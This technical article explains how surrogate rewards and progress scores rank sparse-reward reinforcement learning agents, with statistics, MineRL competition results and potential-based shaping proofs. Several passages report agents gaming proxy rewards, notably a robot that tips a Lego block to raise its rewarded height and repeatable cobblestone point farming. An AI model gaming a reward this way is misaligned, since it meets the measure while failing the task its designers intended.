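# Surrogate rewards for comparing sparse-reward reinforcement learning agents early in training

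## Why agents with sparse rewards cannot be told apart early

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In many tasks, the designer gives a reward only for success. For example, a robot arm gets a point when it touches the target, or a game-playing program gets one when it wins. Every attempt before the first success gets the same reward, so a researcher training several programs cannot tell from the rewards which is getting closer to success.

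Researchers commonly add a second signal that changes gradually, such as the distance between a robot arm and its target. The signal is a surrogate reward if the agent is trained on it, and a progress score if it is only recorded. Either one lets researchers rank agents early in training, which saves computing time if the ranking is right but wastes it if the ranking is wrong.

### Basic terms

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state* (for a robot arm, the positions and speeds of its joints and the target's position). The agent chooses an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, which in general gives a probability for each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the task ends or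 when a time limit cuts it short (*truncation*).

The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step t onwards as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

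A *learning curve* plots the return, or some other measure, against the amount of training. Each curve describes one agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent from the algorithm that produced it, much as one would distinguish a rat from its subspecies. Two agents from the same algorithm differ because they start from different random weights and each generates its own stream of experience. A *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices, and by extension one independent repetition of a training run. People who compare two agents nearly always want to know about the algorithms or settings behind them, so one seed of each is rarely enough.

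### Two tasks that pay only on success

The standard small example is the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, in which an underpowered car must reach a flag on the right-hand hill of a valley. The car starts at rest near the bottom, between positions −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag is at 0.5. The engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The reward is −1 on every step, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Every failed episode therefore returns exactly −200 (before any discounting), whether the car almost reached the flag or never left the bottom.

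That reward is not zero, but it still counts as sparse because a constant reward gives no information about which action was better.

The same problem occurs in the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, where a robot arm must bring its gripper to a random point. The sparse reward is 0 on each step when the gripper is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, and an episode lasts 50 steps. If one agent's gripper stays 6 cm from the target throughout and another's stays 20 cm away, both agents get a return of −50. The environment also has a dense reward, equal to minus the distance in metres, which would give them returns of −3 and −10.

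Discounting can hide differences even among agents that succeed. Patterson and colleagues train an agent in a small maze with a reward of 1 at the exit, 0 elsewhere and γ = 0.99, so an episode of T steps returns 0.99 to the power T − 1. An exit after 1,000 steps returns about 0.00004 and an exit after 2,000 steps far less, but both look like zero on a plot. Early in training, the agent they show reached the exit by luck in under 200 steps, then took so long over its next episode that the curve stays flat at zero for a stretch. A researcher who saw only this part of the curve could not have told that the agent would end near the optimum, leaving the maze in 15 to 17 steps.

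### Nothing for the agent to learn from

Sparsity causes two problems, and it helps to keep them apart because some remedies cure only one.

Sparse rewards are better known as a problem for the agent's own learning. A learning algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the expected return. If every reward so far has been zero, the expected return looks flat to the agent, as Catacora Ocana and colleagues put it, so there is no gradient to follow. The sensible response is to treat all actions as equally good and try them at random, but in a large environment this almost never finds the reward. Their example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN, the deep-learning agent that did well on many other Atari games, never scored above zero in 50 million frames of play.

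*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. With n above 40, there are more than a trillion patterns, and a standard agent will never see any reward other than −1. The paper describes a more informative, "shaped" reward as the standard solution, but instead proposes storing the failed episode and learning from it as if the pattern the agent reached had been the target. At least half of the replayed episodes then contain a reward other than −1.

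How long the flat stretch lasts depends a good deal on what the agent does before it has learned anything. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how often an untrained policy hit the goal in 20,000 steps under various time limits, and found that learning went better where hits were more frequent. They settled on 10 hits per 20,000 steps as enough and used that threshold to choose time limits for four real robots. Researchers can use this count before training to judge whether a task is likely to be learnable, but not to predict which of two agents will learn faster if both start from the same kind of random policy.

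### Nothing for the researcher to compare

The other problem is that an evaluation may fail to separate two agents even if both are learning well. Suppose that, partway through training, one agent succeeds in 0.1% of its episodes and another succeeds three times as often, in 0.3%. If each is run for 200 episodes, the weaker agent has no successes with probability 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82 and the stronger has none with probability 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, so both score zero with probability 0.82 × 0.55 ≈ 0.45.

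The other 55% of cases are not much better. Across all cases, the stronger agent finishes ahead about 39% of the time, the two tie about 50% of the time (nearly always at zero), and the weaker agent finishes ahead about 11% of the time. So when one agent is ahead after 200 episodes, it is the weaker one about one time in five.

To find out how many episodes would settle the matter, the researcher has to fix two error rates. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring a difference where there is none, by convention 5%. The *power* is the chance of detecting a difference that is really there, by convention 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, which applies to robots as well as to medical students:

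n per group = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z-values translate the error rates into distances on the normal curve. For a two-sided 5% level and 80% power they are 1.960 and 0.842, according to the table in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*. Putting in the numbers:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.000999 + 0.002991) / 0.002² ≈ 7,800

That is 7,800 episodes for each agent. (The slightly different formula that Hickey and colleagues prefer gives the same answer to the nearest hundred.) The test would still rely on only about 8 successes for one agent and 23 for the other. In Mountain Car, where a failed episode lasts 200 steps, it would take around 1.6 million steps per agent. The researcher would also have to freeze both agents during the test, since an agent that is still learning has no fixed success rate to measure. This comparison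 may well take more computation than the training it was meant to save.

The problem is confined to the early stage. If the success rates rise to 10% and 30%, still a ratio of three to one, the same formula gives 59 episodes per agent. The early comparison needs so many episodes because successes are rare, and a signal that changes on every episode avoids that difficulty.

The figure of 7,800 episodes applies to two particular frozen agents. Comparing two algorithms takes more, because episodes from the same seed resemble each other. Treating them as independent would be the same mistake that Naqvi and colleagues warn against with students who share a classroom. Their correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. With 200 episodes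 per seed, an ICC of only 0.005 doubles the requirement to about 15,600 episodes, or 78 seeds, for each algorithm. The value 0.005 is illustrative, and the real one could easily be higher in a sparse-reward task, where one lucky seed may start succeeding while the rest still score zero.

Variation between seeds also misleads people when rewards are dense. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose reward is its speed, so the agent receives reward on every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten HalfCheetah training runs with the same algorithm and settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed with p = 0.0016, although only the seeds were different. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) misleads its readers on purpose with a similar example, in which two "famous" algorithms run on HalfCheetah with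 five seeds each appear to differ (p = 0.031) although there is no true difference between them.

The formula that Hickey and colleagues give for comparing averages shows how many seeds a safer design would need. If final success rates vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gap between two algorithms takes 16 seeds of each, and detecting a 2-point gap takes 99, which few people run. Small evaluations of language models have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training these models with reinforcement learning, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ordering changed when it grew to 500 samples.

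### Training on the signal or only logging it

A researcher can use the distance between gripper and target as a surrogate reward, by training the agent on it, or as a progress score, by logging it while the agent trains on the sparse reward. Only the first use affects what the agent learns.

A surrogate reward gives the agent something to learn from and the researcher something to plot, which is why the practice is so popular. But it also trains the agent to raise the same number the researcher uses to judge it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a case from Popov and colleagues, who were training a robot to stack one Lego block on another. For the lifting stage, they rewarded the height of the block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises the bottom face without lifting the block. If they had logged that height without rewarding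 it, a block that fell over by accident might still have been mistaken for a lifted one, but training would not have made such accidents more common.

A progress score changes neither the agent's incentives nor the difficulty of its problem. If no agent has ever received a reward, none has learned from one, and differences in their logged distances reflect random starting weights or exploration habits. The score becomes informative about learning only when the agents have something else to learn from, such as a rare success or the relabelled failures of *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Unlike a progress score, that method gives the agent a training signal, but the success rate still stays at zero until the first real success.

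Two agents trained on the same sparse reward can at least be compared on equal terms, using a shared progress score. If they are trained on different surrogates, their returns are in different units, and neither return measures how often the arm reaches the target. Comparing them then requires a measure independent of both surrogates, normally the *task metric*, the measure of success that the designer ultimately cares about.

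### Where the practice comes from

Much of this began as working advice about debugging. John Schulman gave a talk on the practical side of experiments at the Deep RL Bootcamp (2017), held in Berkeley on 26 and 27 August, where he also lectured on the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO. The best-known written record of the talk is an attendee's notes, Falcon (2017), in *DeepRLHacks*, so the wording is Falcon's and not necessarily Schulman's.

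The notes recommend simplifying a new task until there are "signs of life". One way is to simplify the reward so that it gives fast feedback about whether things are going right. In their example, a robot earns +1 for hitting a target. Because too much happens between the start and the reward, the notes suggest using the distance to the target instead, a surrogate reward that speeds up learning and lets the researcher iterate faster. They also recommend watching episode length, which is a progress score, though they give it no name. An agent that loses every game may be losing more slowly than before, so episode length can improve while the reward stays the same.

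The purpose of the advice matters, because almost any signal that rises with learning is enough when debugging, to check whether the code works at all. Ranking several agents and stopping the lowest-ranked ones requires much more of the signal. The same notes include a cautionary example, a graph in which one of three algorithms seems to do best across seven tasks, although all three are the same algorithm with different seeds.

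### Three questions for anyone who uses such a signal

A useful signal must separate the agents as well as change during training. Even a signal that clearly separates two individual agents may fail to separate the algorithms that produced them. To compare algorithms, the gap between them must be large relative to the spread among seeds of either one, and the HalfCheetah results show how easily five seeds can falsely suggest that it is.

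A progress score may order agents incorrectly. One such score for Mountain Car is the highest position the car reaches. Under the environment's published equations of motion, a car that starts at −0.5 and accelerates right on every step climbs to about −0.27 and rolls back. A car that always accelerates left never gets to the right of its starting point. The score puts the first car well ahead, but neither policy can reach the flag, and backing up the left slope is part of the solution. Researchers have to measure whether the early ranking matches the final one for the task at hand, usually with a rank correlation.

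A progress score does not change what the agents learn, provided nobody tunes the agents against it. A surrogate reward can change it, depending on how the reward is built. If it assigns each state a number and rewards the agent for the change in that number, the set of optimal policies stays the same, but most other surrogates carry no such guarantee. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm, with 30 runs per version of the task, on a distance-based reward and on a reward of −1 per step until the arm came to rest at the target. The distance-based agents learned faster, so anyone judging by the early curves would have picked them, but the −1 agents ended up better, reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. Reward density may not be the whole explanation, because the two reward setups also ended their episodes differently,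 and agents that got +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, in the same fixed-length episodes as the distance-based agents, also did worse than the −1 agents.

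## Building a signal by hand from distances and milestones

To build a signal by hand, the designer lists the steps they think an agent must complete before it can succeed, chooses quantities that the environment can measure as the agent acts, puts them on a common scale, and tests the resulting signal on a random policy and a competent one. The procedure is the same for a surrogate reward and a progress score, but a mistake does more damage in a surrogate reward.

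Mountain Car shows why it helps to write the list first. The car has to build up speed before it can climb to the flag, so its mechanical energy is a better quantity to log than its highest position. Under the environment's equations of motion, the energy per unit of mass is

E = v²/2 + (0.0025/3) sin(3x)

where x is the position and v the speed. A car at rest at −0.5 has to gain about 0.0017 to reach the flag. Accelerating right all the time gains at most 14% of that and accelerating left all the time about 20%, so both policies score as far from success. A car that always accelerates in the direction it is already moving gains energy on almost every step, and it does reach the flag.

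### Scaling and testing

Scaling becomes necessary as soon as a signal combines two quantities. If one term is a distance from 0 to 64 metres and another is a count of items from 0 to 12, the distance will decide most comparisons. A common remedy is to measure each quantity x on a random policy and on a competent one, and rescale it:

x′ = (x − x_random) / (x_competent − x_random)

A random policy then scores 0 and a competent one scores 1. Researchers often report Atari results in this form, with a human player as the competent policy. The reference values differ from paper to paper, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) points out, so anyone who rescales this way should publish the values they used.

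Running the random policy shows whether the signal will change early in training. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy hit the goal, and a designer can do the same for each milestone. If the random policy never reaches even the first milestone, the signal will at first be as flat as the sparse reward.

Running the competent policy shows whether the full score is reachable and whether the signal keeps rising along the way. If no competent agent exists, a person can play instead. Two recent benchmarks used human play in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a full-score walkthrough video for each of 20 maps. In *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people attempted the diamond-finding stage with the same information as the agent. The people succeeded in 22 of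 30 attempts and the agent in 11 of 30, so the stage was hard but possible.

It is also worth running a few policies that should score badly, such as one that stands still or one that repeats a single rewarded action.

### What "smoother" means

For comparing agents, a signal is smoother if it takes more distinct values, starts changing earlier in training, and varies less from episode to episode relative to the gap between the agents. The last property determines how many episodes a comparison needs. Distinguishing two agents that succeed in 0.1% and 0.3% of episodes takes about 7,800 episodes per agent. If the same agents reach an intermediate milestone in 20% and 30% of episodes, distinguishing them by that milestone takes about 290 per agent.

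A signal with many possible values still can't separate agents that all score about the same. Yi and colleagues scored language-model agents on 22 Minecraft milestones worth 10 to 300 points. Three mid-sized models finished within 3.2 points of one another because most of their runs stalled before the first diamond. On a separate task, where the agents had to collect as many types of item as possible, the same models collected 118.7, 93.8 and 69.0 types. But 94% to 98% of each gap came from items made out of surface materials such as wood, so the count separated the models mostly by a skill that has little to do with finding diamonds.

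### Distance to the goal

Distance to the goal is the obvious signal when the task is to reach a place. MineRL, a package of Minecraft environments for reinforcement learning, includes a navigation task with a goal about 64 metres from the start. According to MineRL's *General Information*, the sparse version gives a reward of +100 on arrival, and the dense version also rewards the agent on every tick for getting closer and penalizes it for moving away. Rewarding the change in distance, rather than the distance itself, is a form of potential-based reward shaping, which can preserve the optimal policies. Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022) report in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* that a distance-based reward also helped agents that had to find objects in a simulator.

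A reward based on straight-line distance to the goal misleads the agent when an obstacle blocks the way. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) describes the result as a local optimum, where every small move lowers the reward even though the agent hasn't reached the goal. To get out, the agent has to move away from the goal first.

Suppose an agent stands 1 metre in front of a wall, the goal is 1 metre behind it, and the only door is 6 metres to the side. The agent moves half a metre per step and receives a reward equal to minus its distance to the goal on each of 50 steps. If it walks up to the wall and stays there, its return is about −50. If it goes through the door and waits at the goal, its return is about −80, because it spends many steps far from the goal. The failing agent gets the higher return, and agents trained on this reward would learn to stand at the wall.

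Measuring the distance only at the end of the episode ranks these two agents correctly, since the one that reaches the goal ends 0 metres away and the one stuck at the wall ends 1 metre away. This measure still fails earlier in training, when an agent that has learned to find the door but not to go through it ends about 6 metres away and ranks below the one stuck at the wall. Measuring the distance along the shortest walkable path fixes this, but the designer needs a map.

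*Keeping Your Distance* proposes a remedy that needs no map. It runs pairs of attempts, treats the end point of the closer attempt as an estimate of the local optimum's location, and rewards the agent for avoiding it. This may well help an agent learn, but the reward depends on the agent's behaviour, so two agents' returns are no longer on the same scale. Comparing the agents would require a separate progress score.

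### Milestones, and how often they pay

A milestone is an event that has to happen before success, such as going through the door. The agent gets credit when the event occurs, whichever direction the door lies in, so detours do not reduce its credit. But the signal is flat between milestones.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which a policy has to learn to end up near a rewarded point. Learning time grows with the logarithm of the initial error if the policy starts close to that point. It grows roughly exponentially if the policy starts far away, while the number of time steps makes little difference under typical assumptions. If this result holds beyond the model, designers spacing milestones should worry more about large changes in behaviour between them than about long waits.

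The designer also has to decide whether to reward a milestone once or every time the agent reaches it. The standard version of MineRL's diamond task rewards each required item the first time the agent obtains it in an episode, and the dense version rewards it every time. In the dense version, 1,024 logs are worth as much as the diamond. An agent can also put down a block of cobblestone and dig it up again to earn another 16 points.

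*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) uses a compromise on the same task, rewarding the agent for each needed item until it has the required amount. For example, the agent is rewarded for a second log if it needs one, but not for logs beyond the number it needs.

### The 2019 MineRL competition

The MineRL competition, which first ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, ranked a whole field of agents by milestones on a task that none of them finished. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set-up. Each agent started with nothing in a random Minecraft world and had to obtain a diamond, which requires a chain of tools. The points roughly doubled along the chain:

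| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

Each item earned points only once per episode, and an entry's score was its average over 100 episodes. Teams sent in 662 submissions, and none obtained a diamond. Counting diamonds would have left every entry tied at zero, but with points, the top nine teams' scores in the final round ranged from 7.87 to 61.61.

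The winning average of 61.61 is a little less than an agent would get by reaching the furnace in every episode and then stopping. An agent that made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and collected nothing in the rest would average about the same, so comparing averages alone would not distinguish the two.

For most entrants, the points were both a surrogate reward and a ranking. The second-placed team, mc_rl, trained only on recordings of human play, so for that team the points were only a progress score. In the 2020 edition, AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* barred entrants from adding their own hand-built signals, such as extra reward for approaching trees, but allowed them to reward an agent for reaching novel states.

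The 2019 competition had two rounds. In Round 1, the teams trained their own agents and submitted the finished models. In Round 2, they submitted training code, and the organisers trained each entry from random weights for six days, on at most 8 million frames, with altered actions and visual textures that the teams had never seen. Six teams appear in the top nine of both rounds:

| Team | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Rank among the six, Round 1 → Round 2 |
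|---|---|---|---|
| CraftRL | 33.15 | 23.81 | 1 → 4 |
| CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 | 2 → 1 |
| mc_rl | 27.43 | 42.41 | 3 → 2 |
| I4DS | 23.96 | 40.80 | 4 → 3 |
| UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 | 5 → 5 |
| TD240 | 17.12 | 15.19 | 6 → 6 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With d as each team's change in rank and n as the number of teams, it is

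ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66

Six teams in random order would agree at least this well about 9% of the time.

Even a higher figure would not have validated the points. The training and the visuals changed between the rounds, so a team could move up or down for reasons unrelated to how well the points measure progress. Because both rankings use the same points, agreement between them would show that the points give repeatable results, but not that they predict which team will find diamonds. No team found one, so the rankings could not test that prediction.

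The correlation also depends on which teams are included. The three highest scorers of Round 1 (MeatMountain, xt and shadowyzy) are missing from the Round 2 top nine. They may have dropped out or broken the rules, but if they competed and finished below ninth, the correlation across all nine Round 1 teams would be about −0.5.

The 2020 competition had an even larger jump. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, report that the team cit-ec.de rose from fifth with 6.40 points to first with 72.51. The team switched between rounds from pure imitation to a track that also allowed reinforcement learning, so the two scores come from different methods. The organisers later disqualified the team for breaking the rules.

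### The reward loop

Some of the highest early scores in 2019 came from a bug. Versions of the MineRL package before 0.2.5 contained a reward loop that allowed "arbitrarily high rewards", according to the organisers' forum post *MineRL 0.2.5 Released!*. Version 0.2.5 removed the loop and added the missing reward for cobblestone. In a later *Announcement*, the organisers said they would re-run top entries that used old versions. They gave every team five extra submissions and advised everyone to retrain, since agents trained on the old version had learned from the wrong rewards.

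Entrants had noticed scoring faults with simple checks. In the forum thread *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, one entrant pointed out that a single episode could not produce scores such as 152 and 160. A log is worth 1 point, everything else is worth an even number, and nothing else can be obtained without a log, so any episode total above zero must be odd. An entrant who controlled the agent by hand found that a log gave 2 points. Entrants also found that their local copies gave points for the same item repeatedly. The organisers replied that the leaderboard was showing sums instead of averages, and later that the live scores were double what they should be.

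A few years later, researchers preparing the Minecraft task for *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* found a different fault through human play. An episode could end before the diamond reward arrived, so an agent could have completed the task without receiving credit.

### What became of the task

Nobody obtained a diamond in the 2020 competition either. The first diamonds in the series came in 2021, in a new track that allowed hard-coded behaviour and unlimited training. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the track's winner, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.55 and found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. It trained for 2.5 billion frames, with 20 hand-designed actions and a more elaborate reward of its own. The best entry in the restricted research track, which kept the limit of 8 million frames, scored 76.97 and found no diamond.

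These results allow a small check of the points against the task metric. The runner-up in the open track, X3, scored 442.38 and found a diamond in about 10% of runs. Without the diamond points, WinOrGoHome would have about 430 and X3 about 340, which ranks the two teams in the same order as their diamond rates. Two teams are very little evidence, and their methods were quite different, but even this check was not possible with the 2019 competition's results.

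*Mastering Diverse Domains* then presented the third generation of Dreamer, which learned to find diamonds without human data. The algorithm received a reward of +1 for each of 12 items, and it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in every training run. Several competing algorithms got no further than the iron pickaxe, the item before the diamond. MineRL has since extended the chain of rewarded items to a diamond shovel worth 2,048 points.

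By 2026, diamonds were an early step for some systems. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four language-model agents that had diamonds within two hours and finished the game in just over 27 hours. They played by writing programs for Mineflayer, a library that lets code control a player. Yi and colleagues point out that tools built on Mineflayer can locate ore the player has never seen. When they limited agents to information that was visible or revealed by the agents' own actions, the share of runs that reached a diamond fell from 76–94% to 32–40% for the three mid-sized models. Milestone scores are therefore comparable only between agents with the same access to the game.

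### How the weights decide the order

When each milestone pays once, the expected score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wₖ is the weight of milestone k and pₖ is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches it. If one agent reaches every milestone at least as often as another, no choice of positive weights can put it behind. Otherwise the weights may decide the order.

Suppose agent A always reaches milestone 5 and stops there. Agent B reaches milestone 8 in one episode out of ten and milestone 3 in the others. With doubling weights (1, 2, 4 and so on), reaching milestone k is worth 2ᵏ − 1 points in total. A scores 31 and B scores 0.1 × 255 + 0.9 × 7 = 31.8, so B is ahead. With equal weights of 1, A scores 5 and B scores 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, so A is ahead. If each weight is r times the one before, B is ahead only when r is above about 1.97.

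Steep weights also make the ranking noisier. Over 100 episodes, B's average under doubling weights has a standard error of about 7.4 points, while its expected lead over A is only 0.8, so B would come out ahead in only about 55% of such evaluations. Under equal weights, A would win almost every time. WinOrGoHome's score of 645.55 is noisy for the same reason. The 21 diamonds contributed 215 of those points, and chance variation in the number of diamonds alone gives the score a standard error of about 42.

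Kanervisto and colleagues chose steep weights to favor agents that came closer to a diamond over agents that reliably collected the early items. Otherwise, an entrant could perfect collecting the early items without attempting the rest. This choice makes sense if occasionally getting far predicts future success better than reliably collecting the early items. It may, since an agent can learn from the runs that get far, but the competition did not test this. Agent A is better for a designer who wants reliability at the current stage.

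Penalties also need weights. LiveCraft counts every checkpoint in a survival stage equally and doesn't subtract points for deaths, which Xie and colleagues report separately. In their main setting, where no system completed a task, GLM-5.3 Flash averaged 12.8 points with 9.6 deaths per run, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.5 points with 2.9 deaths. Subtracting half a point per death would reverse their order, with GPT-6 Astra at about 10 points and GLM-5.3 Flash at 8.0. Neither ranking is secure, because there was only one run per stage.

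Publishing the success rate for each milestone lets readers apply their own weights. Yi and colleagues publish these rates because their point values are "set by design", and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) gives them for eight Minecraft agents over 1,000 episodes. A fine-tuned version of VPT, a model trained on video of human play, collected logs in 84.3% of episodes, compared with 71.4% for a simple imitation agent. But VPT made a crafting table, which comes only a few steps later, in 4.7% of episodes, compared with 63.8% for the imitation agent. The imitation agent also had the higher rate for every later item up to the iron ingot, so ranking the two agents by their first milestone would have given the wrong order for all of these items.

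## Potential-based shaping, and why it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged

Hand-chosen distances and weights can change what an agent learns, and the designer may not find out until training ends. One family of surrogate rewards comes with a proof that the optimal policies stay the same. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, usually an estimate of how close the state is to success. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives the environment reward plus

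F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F preserves the set of optimal policies for any potential, even a badly chosen one. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

The result also holds for policies that are far from optimal, so shaping preserves the whole ranking, including ties. This is a problem for early comparisons, because if two agents both earn no reward from the environment, the full surrogate return cannot distinguish them either.

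### The proof

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up its discounted shaping rewards, with t running from 0 to T − 1:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each step adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), and the next step subtracts exactly that amount, so only the two ends survive. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every episode from s₀ by the same constant. For every policy π,

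V′(π) = V(π) − Φ(s₀)

where V is the expected return from s₀ on the environment reward alone and V′ is the same with shaping. If one policy beats another by 0.2 without shaping, it beats it by 0.2 with shaping.

In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the original paper, presents a proof that does not need episodes. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each action in terms of the values one step later, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task.

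If episodes begin in different states, the shift is the average of −Φ(s₀), which is still the same for every policy. But in a small evaluation, one agent may by chance start in states with higher potentials. Testing all agents on the same starting states removes this noise, as does adding Φ(s₀) back to each episode's return.

### Zero potential at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can change which policy the agent prefers if terminal states keep a nonzero potential. In his example, the agent chooses between two terminal states, g₁ and g₂. Reaching g₁ earns nothing from the environment and reaching g₂ earns 100, but the potential is 1,000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the agent learns to prefer g₁ for any γ above about 0.10. Setting the potential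 of every terminal state to zero prevents this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated.

Grześ also sets the potential to zero when a time limit stops an episode, even if the same state keeps its potential in other episodes. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the potential in this case because the task has not ended. They show that keeping it changes the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γᵀ max|Φ|. With their 324-step limit, γ = 0.99 and potentials between −1 and 0, this bound is about 0.08.

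Whether to set the potential to zero when an episode reaches its time limit depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, the potential there must be zero for shaping to leave the ranking of policies exactly unchanged. If it estimates the reward that would have followed, the state is not an ending and should keep its potential. All agents in a comparison should follow the same rule.

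### A corridor with five states

Suppose a corridor has states 0 to 4. The agent starts at 0, can move left, move right or stay put, and receives an environment reward of 1 on reaching the goal at 4. Let γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = s, except that Φ(4) = 0. The agent that walks straight to the goal collects these shaping rewards:

| Step | Shaping reward F | Discount | Discounted F | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
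| 0 → 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 → 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.720 | 1.620 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.567 | 2.187 |
| 3 → 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 0.729 | −2.187 | 0 |

The shaping rewards sum to zero, so the agent's total return is 0.729, exactly what it would be without shaping. The shaping total is also zero for an agent that walks to state 3 and stays there forever. It loses 0.3 on every step it waits, and the discounted losses add up to 2.187, which cancels the shaping reward it earned on the way. An agent that waits at state 1 also has a shaping total of zero. Both waiting agents have environment and shaped returns of zero, although the first got much closer to the goal.

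Suppose a time limit stops the episode after three steps and the last state keeps its potential. An agent that ends at state 3 has a shaped return of 2.187, and one that ends at state 1 has 0.729. These returns are just the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), which is 0.729 × 3 for the first agent and 0.729 × 1 for the second, so the surrogate only appears to separate them. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit makes both returns zero again.

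The leftover term is also a poor way to rank agents, because it can place a failed agent above a successful one. If the limit is four steps, the agent that stops at state 3 has a return of 0.9⁴ × 3 ≈ 1.97, while the agent that reaches the goal has 0.729. The failed agent ranks higher for every time limit up to 13 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, the leftover is only about 0.015 at state 3 and 0.005 at state 1.

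Potential-based shaping changes the return of every complete episode from the same start state by the same amount. It therefore adds no information about which agent succeeds more often, and it does not reduce the number of episodes needed to compare agents.

### Training logs that add up rewards without discounting

The cancellation works only for discounted sums, and training logs often plot the plain sum of an episode's rewards. For the shaping part, that sum is

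Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)]

The last term depends on where the agent spends its time. If potentials are negative, as when Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the agent collects a small positive amount on every step it spends away from the goal.

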